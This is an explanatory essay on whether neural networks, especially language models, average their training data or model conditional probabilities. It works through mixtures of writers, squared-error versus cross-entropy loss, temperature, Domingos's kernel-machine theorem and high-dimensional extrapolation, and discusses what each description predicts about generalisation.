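# Do neural networks average their training data or model conditional probabilities? What each description predicts about generalisation

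## The two descriptions and the terms they need

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text produces new writing.

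Explanations of neural networks tend to use one of two short descriptions. The first is that a network outputs an average of its training data. The second is that it models a conditional distribution, the probability of each possible output given the input. Both are correct on some reading. They seem to differ on novelty, because an average sounds confined to the middle of the existing data, while a conditional distribution can assign probability to a sentence nobody has written.

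### Chiang's claim and one defence of it

The best-known wording of the first description comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who wrote that large language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have ...". *The New Yorker* published his essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", in August 2024, and he expanded on it in a Princeton lecture in March 2025. *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, recounts the lecture.

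The sentence belongs to a longer argument, which the political scientist Henry Farrell lays out in Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*. Art comes from making a lot of choices, around ten thousand of them for a ten-thousand-word story. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes very few, so the program has to fill in the rest. It fills them in with an average of other people's choices, which converges on the least interesting ones available, or else it mimics a particular style. (The second option tends to drop out when people quote the line.)

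Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel “average”*, an undated blog post, argues that the phrase is correct at a fundamental level. It says that training places every word at a point in a mathematical space, with related words close together. Asked for the capital of Japan in the Heian period, the model takes a weighted sum of the positions of the question's words, giving "Heian" more weight than "the", and answers with a word near the result, Kyoto. The post treats a weighted sum of vectors as equivalent to an average and concludes that the model is an averaging machine.

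This argument doesn't quite work, because a weighted sum is an average only if the weights are non-negative and add up to one. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, 10 and 0 combine to give 20, which does not lie between them. More seriously, the average in the post is of the positions of the words in the question, whereas Chiang was talking about the choices of other writers. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, do take weighted averages of vectors at many points, but other layers then transform the results in non-linear ways, and the final output is a list of probabilities. The averaging inside the model doesn't make that output an average of what writers chose. The post's complaint that the results are often mediocre or stereotypical is more convincing, though blandness could have causes other than averaging.

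### The view from the prompt

In the rival description, the model's predictions depend on the text it has to continue. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on using the language model GPT-3 to stand in for survey respondents, gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" might be likely and "bananas" unlikely. If "come" is changed to "eat", the order reverses. A single average over all the training text could not produce this reversal, since the training text is the same for both prompts.

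Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, treated every prompt as a question about which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to "The first person to walk on the Moon was" for the same reason that "little star" is a good reply to "Twinkle twinkle". Readers took this as a put-down of language models. Shanahan (2024), in *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”*, replied that the earlier paper was about the use of words and that he does not endorse reductionism.

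Others have stressed how much the prediction might require. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that predicting a document well means working out what sort of person is likely to have written it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a good predictor also needs some model of the world around the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" requires knowing how to do long multiplication. These are claims about what excellent prediction would need, and whether training produces these abilities is a separate empirical question.

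### A small example, and the terms

Suppose an input x occurs 100 times in the training data. The output is 0 in 60 of those cases and 10 in the other 40.

The *conditional distribution*, written p(y|x), gives the probability of each possible output y for a given input x. Here it is 0.6 for 0 and 0.4 for 10. The *conditional mean* is the average output for that input, a single value. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which never occurs in the data. The *mode* is the most probable output, here 0.

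The *empirical distribution* puts all its probability on the training examples, here those hundred cases. The *population distribution* is the wider distribution they were sampled from, and its share of zeros need not be 0.6. With a sample of a hundred, a population share anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7 would be unsurprising. For a language model, the population is text, which is not the same as the world the text is about. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas when writing about them.

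The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that have non-zero probability under it. For the empirical distribution, that is the set of inputs in the training data. The population's support is usually far larger, especially for text. Vocabularies typically run from about 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). Even with 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible strings of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than any training set could hold.

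### Three things "average" can mean

The simplest reading is an average of outputs, which gives 4 in the example. Such an average can be a value already known to be wrong. In his lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton asks how many times the earth rotates on its axis each year. Someone who remembers that the answer differs by one from the usual 365.25 days, but not in which direction, should bet on 364.25 and 366.25. The average of the two is 365.25, which this person has already ruled out. For words, it is hard to say what an average of outputs would be, since there is no word halfway between "home" and "bananas".

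An average can also be a *mixture*, which is a weighted average of probability distributions. Suppose one writer always follows x with 0 and another always follows it with 10. Mixing them in proportions 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. It never gives 4, the weighted average of the outputs, because a mixture averages only the probabilities.

This matters for the dispute, because a conditional distribution over text by many writers simply is a mixture. By the ordinary rules of probability,

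p(y|x) = Σₐ p(a|x) · p(y|x, a),

where the sum runs over the possible writers a. Anyone who says in this sense that a language model averages over writers is agreeing with the conditional description. But the weights p(a|x) depend on the context, and they can move a long way in a few words. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* uses the case of a document whose hidden setting is "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" and "wine" more probable throughout.

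Andreas built a toy example that shows how far the weights can move. In it, three equally common types of author write an encyclopedia, with one author per article. A-types write only propositions from list A, B-types write only from list B, and O-types draw on both lists, even when the propositions contradict each other. If the lists are equally long and do not overlap, the first proposition in an article comes from list A with probability ½. After one A-proposition, B-types are ruled out, and the odds that the author is an A-type rather than an O-type are 2 to 1. After four in a row, the odds are 16 to 1, and the next proposition comes from list A with probability 33/34.

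Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and sampled new articles from it. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an O-type. If the network had drawn every proposition from one fixed blend of the three authors, fewer than one article in a thousand would have drawn only on list A. Andreas could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy after five tokens. Setting that state to its average over A-type articles made the network produce A-type propositions 89% of the time. Here, literally averaging internal vectors produced text typical of one type of author. This was a toy experiment, and Andreas is clear that real models track their authors much less cleanly.

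The remaining reading is a weighted sum over training examples. Such a rule gives each stored example a weight according to how similar its input is to the new one, and adds up the stored outputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · yᵢ.

The function that scores the similarity is a *kernel*. The simplest related method is nearest-neighbour prediction, which Hinton describes as just storing the training cases, perhaps with some local smoothing. Some theorems allow a trained network to be written as a similar weighted sum. This formula is compatible with both descriptions because it doesn't specify what the yᵢ are. If each of the hundred cases has weight 1/100 and yᵢ is the number 0 or 10, the sum is 4. If yᵢ is instead (1, 0) for an outcome of 0 and (0, 1) for an outcome of 10, the sum is (0.6, 0.4), which is the conditional distribution. The weights can also be negative, in which case the result can lie outside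 the range of the examples.

### Why the loss function decides

A network's loss is the number that training is designed to reduce. The loss determines which summary of the data a perfect fit would reproduce.

Take squared error first. If the network outputs f for the input x, its expected loss is E[(y − f)² | x]. Write m for the conditional mean, add and subtract it inside the bracket, and the cross term vanishes, leaving

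E[(y − f)² | x] = Var(y|x) + (m − f)².

The network can't change the variance, so the best it can do is f = m. In the example, answering 4 gives an average squared error of 24, compared with 40 for answering 0 and 60 for answering 10, so 4 has the lowest error even though it is never correct. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derived this result for neural networks and explained what it means in practice for problems with several correct answers. In one of its examples, a robot arm has to reach a given point. Two settings of the joints may reach it, but the average of the two will generally miss. Hinton notes that minimising squared error amounts to assuming that the answers scatter in a single bell curve around the network's output.

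Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, works differently. The network outputs a probability q(y|x) for every possible y, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the output that occurred. The expected loss splits in two:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which the network cannot change. The other term, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative. Because log z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, the sum Σ p log(q/p) = −KL(p‖q) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero. The divergence equals zero only when q = p, so the conditional distribution minimises cross-entropy. In the example, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), where q is the probability given to 0, and setting the slope to zero gives q = 0.6. Putting all the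 probability on 0 would make the loss infinite, because 10 sometimes occurs.

Bishop adds that, with the flag coding above, a network trained with cross-entropy also outputs a conditional average. The average is over flags, so it is a probability. Squared error on the same flags has the same minimum. Averaging and modelling a conditional distribution are then the same operation, and the disagreement is over what is being averaged.

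Both derivations assume a network flexible enough to represent the best answer, and both hold for whichever distribution supplies the expectation. If the expectation is over the population, the minimum is the population's p(y|x). Actual training uses the empirical distribution, in which a long passage usually occurs only once, so a perfect fit would give probability 1 to the token that followed it. For a passage that isn't in the training data, the network's output doesn't affect the training loss. That output depends on *inductive bias*, which is whatever in the architecture and training method favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* notes that without some assumption about how the next word depends on its context, no method, transformers included, can learn at a better rate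 than a table of counts of short word sequences.

### Temperature

A language model gives probabilities, and something still has to pick a token. *Temperature* is the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. As Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, define it, temperature t raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

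qₜ(y|x) = q(y|x)^(1/t) / Σ q(y′|x)^(1/t).

At t = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.5 the rule squares them, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, or about 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. As t approaches zero, the probability of the mode, the most likely outcome, approaches 1. As t increases, the probabilities become more equal.

| Rule | Output for the example input | Chance that two draws agree |
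|---|---|---|
| Squared error | always 4 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 2 | 0 with 0.55, 10 with 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 1 | 0 with 0.6, 10 with 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.5 | 0 with 0.69, 10 with 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature near 0 | always 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the collision probability, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses to measure repetitiveness in language models. The top and bottom rows have the same collision probability, although one is a mean and the other a mode. Repetition alone therefore doesn't show whether anything was averaged. In everyday speech, "average" often means typical, which is closer to the mode.

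No temperature produces a 4, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Real language models never assign an exact zero, though, so raising the temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Verine and colleagues show that, as a result, coverage of the target distribution commonly rises with temperature up to a point, then falls below its level at temperature 1.

Software applies temperature to one token at a time. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from applying it to whole texts, for which exact sampling is intractable. For example, a text might start with A with probability 0.4, followed by only one possible continuation, or with B with probability 0.6, followed by one of three equally likely continuations. Near zero temperature, sampling token by token picks B and produces a text with probability 0.2. Applying the same temperature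 to whole texts would instead pick the most probable text, which starts with A and has probability 0.4.

### Base models and products

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. *Post-training* is the training, by examples, preferences or reinforcement learning, that turns it into a product. The derivation for cross-entropy applies directly to the base model, but how far it applies to the product is contested. Shanahan held that the result of post-training is still a model of the distribution of human text, "slightly perturbed". Marks and colleagues similarly hold that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, among the many that the base model can already simulate.

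Wagner and Abend see a bigger change of purpose. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that estimates the distribution should give heads a probability of 0.6. A model meant to guess the next toss should say heads every time, because that is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Training for correct or well-liked responses therefore shifts probability towards the top answer. The standard formula for the ideal result of preference training, which Skobelev and colleagues restate, multiplies each base-model probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward for the output and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If the reward for 0 exceeds the reward for 10 by twice β, the 0.6 in the running example becomes 0.92. Whether preference training is a slight perturbation depends on the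 size of the rewards and of β.

### What to expect of new outputs

An average of outputs stays within the range of the outputs averaged. If networks average their training examples, an input with several good answers should get a compromise between them, and no output should be better than the best example or more extreme than the most extreme one. The outputs could still be new in a limited sense, as 4 is new when it is the average of 3 and 5. A network that reliably gives one of the good answers instead of a compromise would count against this description.

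Every text drawn from a mixture of writers is one that at least one of them could have produced. The mixture therefore cannot produce a compromise between writers, or a text that requires combining what two writers know separately. How new its texts can be depends on how broad each writer's distribution is. If the distributions cover only the sentences the writers left behind, the mixture can only repeat those sentences, but if they cover everything the writers might have said, most of its output will be new to any reader.

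If the output is a weighted sum over training examples, its behaviour depends on the weights. Close to a training input, one example may dominate, and the output should be nearly a copy of that example's stored output. Far from all training inputs, non-negative weights that add up to one keep the output within the range of the stored outputs, but other weights can let it fall outside. This description can also be tested by removing examples. Removing those with the most weight should change the output, and removing the rest should barely affect it.

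The conditional description makes opposite predictions depending on whether the model matches the empirical distribution or the population. A perfect model of the empirical distribution would reproduce its training data, and its behaviour on any other input would be undetermined. A perfect model of the population would give 9,716 as the product of 347 and 28 whether or not that calculation appeared in training, provided that most people who write out the working get it right. Its outputs would also be as varied as the population. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of model and target differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), so a base model with nearly the lowest possible loss on fresh text cannot be much more repetitive than the text. Chatbots often give similar answers, but this is consistent with the result because a low temperature or post-training could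 produce such answers from a varied base model.

The conditional description also fails outside the population's support. The probability of y given x is the probability of both together divided by the probability of x, so if x has probability zero, the result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Inside the support, the conditional probabilities are defined, but a system may still depart from them. For example, people have often written "Here is a proof of" followed by the name of a famous open conjecture, and what came next was nearly always wrong. A faithful model of human text should therefore continue with a flawed proof. If a system produces a correct one, either later training or its inductive bias has made its distribution differ from that of human text.

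## Theorems about what training fixes and what it leaves open

Over a whole training text, the cross-entropy loss splits in the same way as it does for a single input. Let context c (the text so far) occur n_c times among N positions, and let p̂(y|c) be the share of those occurrences in which token y came next. This gives an entropy and a divergence for each context:

training loss = Σ_c (n_c/N) · [H(p̂(·|c)) + KL(p̂(·|c)‖q(·|c))].

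An unconstrained model can adjust its probabilities for each context separately, so it can bring every divergence to zero and reproduce the empirical distribution. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* also expresses next-token training as a sum over distinct contexts, each followed by only a few different tokens, and examines when a model can reach the entropy lower bound.

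For example, if the corpus is "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", the best model gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 after "the", and "dog" 1/3. After "the dog", it gives "sat" a probability of 1, although most readers would guess that dogs can run too. After "the bird", which isn't in the corpus, any probabilities fit the training data equally well. Sampling from the model produces only the three training sentences. By the same argument, the best image generator can only reproduce its training images.

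So when a real language model writes a new sentence, either something constrained how it could fit the data or training stopped before reaching the minimum. A network uses the same parameters for every context, so a change that makes "ran" more likely after "the cat" will usually affect the prediction after "the dog" as well. Whether that effect is sensible depends on the network's inductive bias, which the formula above does not describe.

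### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that enough data would not solve this, even though the empirical distribution would then be close to the population. Theorists often study networks in the "interpolation regime", where a network has enough parameters to fit its training data almost perfectly. Many parameter settings do this, and the usual question is which of them also have a low loss on fresh data from the same distribution (the test loss). For large language models, Reizinger and colleagues prefer to think of a "saturation regime", where the test loss is also near its minimum. Many different models can reach that minimum too.

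Their main example uses strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, so it has probability zero in this language and the true distribution of its continuations is undefined. A trained model will continue it anyway, and the completed string could still satisfy the equal-count rule, for example if the model adds bb.

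Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of up to 256 letters and tested it on prompts of eight letters. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin a legal string (from aaaabbbb to aaaaaaaa), and the other 251 are outside the support of the training distribution. The researchers also trained two comparison models with an extra loss term, which rewarded unbalanced continuations of illegal prompts in one model and balanced continuations in the other.

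| Training | Loss on fresh legal strings | Illegal prompts completed with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra term for unbalanced completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra term for balanced completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The three models' losses differ by about as much as those of repeated runs, so all three have learned the conditional distribution about equally well wherever it is defined. But their behaviour on illegal prompts ranges from never following the rule to usually following it. Knowing only that a model "learns the conditional distribution" is therefore not enough to identify which row it belongs to.

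The comparison models' training data included illegal prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training could have produced the results in any of the three rows. Ordinary training was fairly consistent across 20 runs, with between 34% and 63% of completions balanced, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias. That must be right in the broad sense, since nothing in the ordinary training data bears on how to complete illegal prompts, but it leaves open which feature of the architecture or training method was responsible.

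Similarly, two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, and further training may then change them in different ways. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. Training the larger network itself led to a different solution with the same loss, and after fine-tuning the accuracies of the two differed by 10%. Even an exact description of the distribution a base model has learned may therefore not be enough to predict how the model will behave after further training.

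### What training recovers from mixed sources

In the mixture that training recovers from many writers' text, a writer's weight depends on how much they wrote in similar contexts, not on their accuracy. If 900 pages repeat a mistake and 100 pages correct it, and nothing in the context distinguishes them, a model minimises its loss by giving the correction a probability of 0.1. If the corrections all appear in the style of a medical journal, a prompt in that style can raise the probability to nearly 1.

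How much a model can learn about the separate writers depends on the length of the documents. The 60–40 split between 0 and 10 in the running example could come from two kinds of writer, one that always puts 0 and one that always puts 10, or from a single kind that picks at random. If each document contains one answer, the two cases produce identical data, so a model can't distinguish them however much data it has. If each document contains two answers, consistent writers always give the same answer twice, while random ones do so only 52% of the time. After a first answer of 0, the probability of a second 0 is 1 with consistent writers and 0.6 with random ones. A model trained on the longer documents has to learn this difference to reach the minimum loss, as Andreas's small network did with its encyclopedia authors, but it still wouldn't learn which kind of writer was right.

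Inferring the source from the text so far is also one explanation of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues modelled training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state produces each token and then changes. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model with the exact conditional distribution of such a mixture would give the right answer to a new case once the prompt held enough examples.

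A model with almost the right distribution might still answer wrongly. Reizinger and colleagues proved that for any ε > 0 and long enough prompts, some distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the mixture gets the answer wrong. Their distribution copies the mixture everywhere except at the last token of prompts in the worked-example format, where it moves the two highest probabilities to just either side of their average, in reversed order. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for the right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one might become 0.44 and 0.46. This adds a divergence of at most log(2/(1 − δ)) times the probability of meeting such a prompt, where δ is the gap between the new values. That probability shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If one document in a million had this format and δ were 0.02, the expected loss per document would rise by less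 than a millionth.

This version of the argument matters more for real language models than the one about illegal strings. Human text contains so many typing errors, jokes and fragments that few prompts can have a probability of exactly zero, but a great many have a tiny one. Low test loss constrains properties of the text as a whole, such as its overall repetitiveness, but hardly constrains how a model handles one rare kind of prompt. However, the proof shows only that a bad model with low loss exists, and gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find it. In practice, models do learn in context, including small ones whose loss is well above the minimum.

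### Domingos's theorem

The other description of a network, as a weighted sum over its training examples, has a theorem of its own. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived it from the way training changes a network, whatever its architecture. A kernel machine stores training examples and predicts with

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where K is the kernel, the xᵢ are the stored inputs, and the coefficients aᵢ usually depend on the stored outputs.

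The proof is short. Write θ for the network's parameters and ∇f(x) for the gradient of its output at x, which is a list of how fast that output changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the steps are infinitely small, the parameters follow a smooth path, the gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The loss is a sum over training examples. By the chain rule, its gradient is also a sum, with one term per example:

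dθ/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Here L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output for that example. For squared error (with the conventional factor of ½), it is the current error, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

Now consider some other input x, which need not be in the training data. Its output changes only because the parameters change, so df(x)/dt is the dot product of ∇f(x) with dθ/dt:

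df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Kₜ is the tangent kernel. It is large when the parameter changes that would alter the output at xᵢ would also alter the output at x. Correcting an error on one example therefore moves the outputs for all inputs that depend on the same parameters in the same way. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f_final(x) = f_initial(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

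To get the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ over training. He then multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, so the coefficient aᵢ becomes minus the average of L′ᵢ along the path, weighted by Kₜ. The term b is the output of the untrained network.

Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. He described a network's weights as "effectively a superposition of the training examples". They are a superposition in the sense that integrating the equation for dθ/dt gives the initial parameters plus one vector for each training example, built from the gradients at that example. He thought this explained why networks seem to replay whole training instances and why their performance can drop quickly as inputs move away from the data.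 He also thought it cast doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations, since gradient descent only selects among features that the architecture already supplies.

### How much the theorem implies

The derivation is sound, but the formula does not fully support the conclusion. One reason is that the quantities L′ᵢ are errors, not stored outputs, so combining them is quite different from retrieving examples and averaging them. With cross-entropy, each example raises the score of the token that followed and lowers the scores of the alternatives. This effect shrinks as the prediction improves, so an example that the network already predicted well contributes very little.

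The coefficients also differ from those of an ordinary kernel machine, where each example has one coefficient that stays the same for every query. In Domingos's formula, aᵢ is an average weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), so it changes with x, as Domingos himself notes. His alternative sets every coefficient to −1 and moves the errors into the kernel, but the resulting "kernel" depends on the training example's label and is no longer symmetric between the two inputs, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of similarity. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), whether the formula covers a wider class of models than kernel machines is a matter of discussion.

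More importantly, training shapes the kernel. A classical kernel machine compares inputs with a function usually chosen in advance, perhaps based on the distance between them. The path kernel depends on the route the parameters took during training, and thus on the data, so two inputs that look nothing alike can be close under it. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which are close in gradient space however far apart they are on the axis. The tangent kernel stays fixed only in the limit of infinitely wide networks, with suitable starting values and learning rates. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, note that the best practical networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by substantial margins, which suggests that the changes in the kernel improve performance. Kernel machines can learn their features too, but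 then saying that a network only compares inputs with stored examples rules out very little, because its predictions depend on which inputs it has learned to treat as similar.

Finally, nothing in the proof makes the weights positive or makes them add up to one. Fitting a line through the origin shows what difference this makes. The model is f(x) = θx with a single parameter that starts at zero, and the training examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The gradient of θx with respect to θ is x, so the tangent kernel is K(x, x′) = x · x′ throughout training. The gradient flow is

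dθ/dt = −[(θ − 1) · 1 + (2θ − 2) · 2] = −5(θ − 1),

which gives θ = 1 − e^(−5t). The errors on the two examples are −e^(−5t) and −2e^(−5t), and their integrals over all of training are −1/5 and −2/5. Multiplying by the kernel, the first example contributes x/5 to the final output and the second contributes 4x/5. As multiples of the stored outputs 1 and 2, that is a weight of x/5 on the first and 2x/5 on the second.

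| Input x | Weight on (1, 1) | Weight on (2, 2) | Sum of weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

At x = 10 the prediction is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, five times the largest output in the data. This model is a kernel machine in the strictest sense, with a fixed kernel and coefficients that don't depend on the query. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the two training outputs but still falls outside their range.

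A different kernel would give a different prediction from the same two points. If similarity falls off with distance as a bell curve of width 1, and the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the prediction at x = 10 is just under 2. Without the rescaling, an ordinary kernel machine with that kernel predicts almost exactly zero there, because both examples are far away. Of the three predictions, 10 is the best if the data came from a straight line and might be the worst if they came from a curve that levels off. The formula is the same in each case, and the choice of kernel determines the assumption about what happens far from the data.

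The line also shows that the weights describe how training reached a prediction and needn't indicate what the prediction would have been without a given example. The example (2, 2) contributes 8 of the 10 units of the prediction at x = 10. But retraining without it still gives θ = 1, from (1, 1) alone, so the prediction is still 10. The weight of (1, 1) rises from 2 to 10.

### Real training runs, and where networks failed

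Domingos's proof needs infinitely small steps, and he left open how well the result holds for larger ones. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, proved that for finite steps, and for networks with several outputs, the formula holds up to an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For linear regression the error vanishes. In general, the guarantee can be weak. Their first experiment used 10,000 steps of size 0.01, which makes that sum 1, as large as the outputs the network was supposed to produce (1 or −1). The actual error may be far smaller, because gradients shrink as the fit improves, but the bound doesn't establish that. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for finite networks and finite steps.

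Most networks also learn from small random batches of examples, with optimisers more elaborate than plain gradient descent. Courtois and colleagues could not find an equivalent of the theorem for the popular optimiser Adam. Guo and colleagues have since proved versions for Adam, RMSprop and stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum. With momentum, the influence of earlier errors decays exponentially, while RMSprop and Adam rescale the directions in which the kernel compares gradients. These results hold for the network's expected output, averaged over the randomness of training, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. A single trained network can differ from that average. The proofs also assume smooth networks, which excludes the common ReLU activation (it replaces negative numbers with zero) except within regions where the pattern of active units doesn't change.

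So something like Domingos's formula holds for much realistic training. Courtois and colleagues also asked whether it limits what networks can learn, using tasks that a simple known procedure solves perfectly.

In one experiment, the input was a row of 64 positions with exactly two marked, and the task was to determine whether the middle of the row lay between the marks. Looking up the nearest training example by ordinary distance doesn't work, because two rows equally far from a third can have different answers. A small network trained on 1,024 rows classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Under the network's own tangent kernel, normalised for size, the rows most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one mark with it. With more than two marks, plain gradient descent no longer gave this accuracy outside the training set, but switching to Adam restored it.

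A harder task was to fill in the gaps between marks in a row of 128, which only requires reading from left to right and switching between "inside" and "outside" at each mark. Courtois and colleagues designed an architecture that could do this exactly with as few as two channels (parallel sets of features). Training always found the solution with eight or more channels, but with fewer it did so only when it started very close to the solution. After training only on rows with ten marks, the network had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty. This success was fragile, since enlarging one of the filters stopped the network from converging, and adding many more layers led to a solution whose error grew from about 0.001 on rows with ten marks to 0.01 on rows with twenty.

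The last task was two-dimensional. The network had to colour in the inside of a shape, given its outline. It was a U-Net, a standard architecture for image processing, trained on 10,000 shapes. Courtois and colleagues scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area. It scored 99.80% and correctly filled some unseen shapes that might confuse a person, but it scored 51% on a more convoluted outline. A network that had learned the procedure for telling inside from outside would have filled that outline correctly too.

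Courtois and colleagues took the failures as support for Domingos's view that networks interpolate between known cases, which gives no reason to expect them to do well far from those cases. The failures are real, and they are a good reason not to assume that a network with near-perfect test results has learned the underlying rule. I expect any account of generalisation will have to accommodate them.

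The theorem doesn't predict these failures, though. It also holds for the network that got all 2,016 rows right and for the line that was correct at x = 10, so it can't explain why another network failed. The difference has to lie in the kernel each network acquired.

### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

"Interpolation" has two senses, and people who say that networks "merely interpolate" often switch between them. In the sense used in "interpolation regime", a network interpolates if it fits its training data exactly, whatever it predicts for other inputs. In the geometric sense, a prediction is interpolation if the new input lies between the training inputs, and extrapolation if it doesn't. The fitted line interpolates in the first sense because it passes through both points, but its prediction at x = 10 is extrapolation in the second.

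In many dimensions, "between" needs a definition. The usual one is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this definition and observed that when data have many intrinsic dimensions, a model must extrapolate even if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its boundary.

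Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new points in high dimensions almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. With 99 training points and 100 independent coordinates, a new point has a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest of the hundred points on any one coordinate. Its chance of staying within the training range on all 100 coordinates is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and being in the hull is a much stricter condition.

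Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N others goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. As a rough guide for finite d, the threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50, and 11 trillion for 100. The ImageNet photographs they used have 150,528 pixel values each, and the threshold for that many dimensions is a number with more than 22,000 digits.

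Photographs fill only a small, thin part of the space of possible pixel values, but Balestriero and colleagues found in simulations that this doesn't make new samples more likely to fall inside the hull of the training data if that part is curved. The likelihood depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and even a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions. They also tested the 512 features computed by a trained image network. Using ten features chosen at random, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images on each of three datasets. With thirty, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the two sets of photographs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly reports that classifying images takes significant extrapolation in a feature space of 64 dimensions. Since networks classify images outside the hull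 well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being inside or outside it is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

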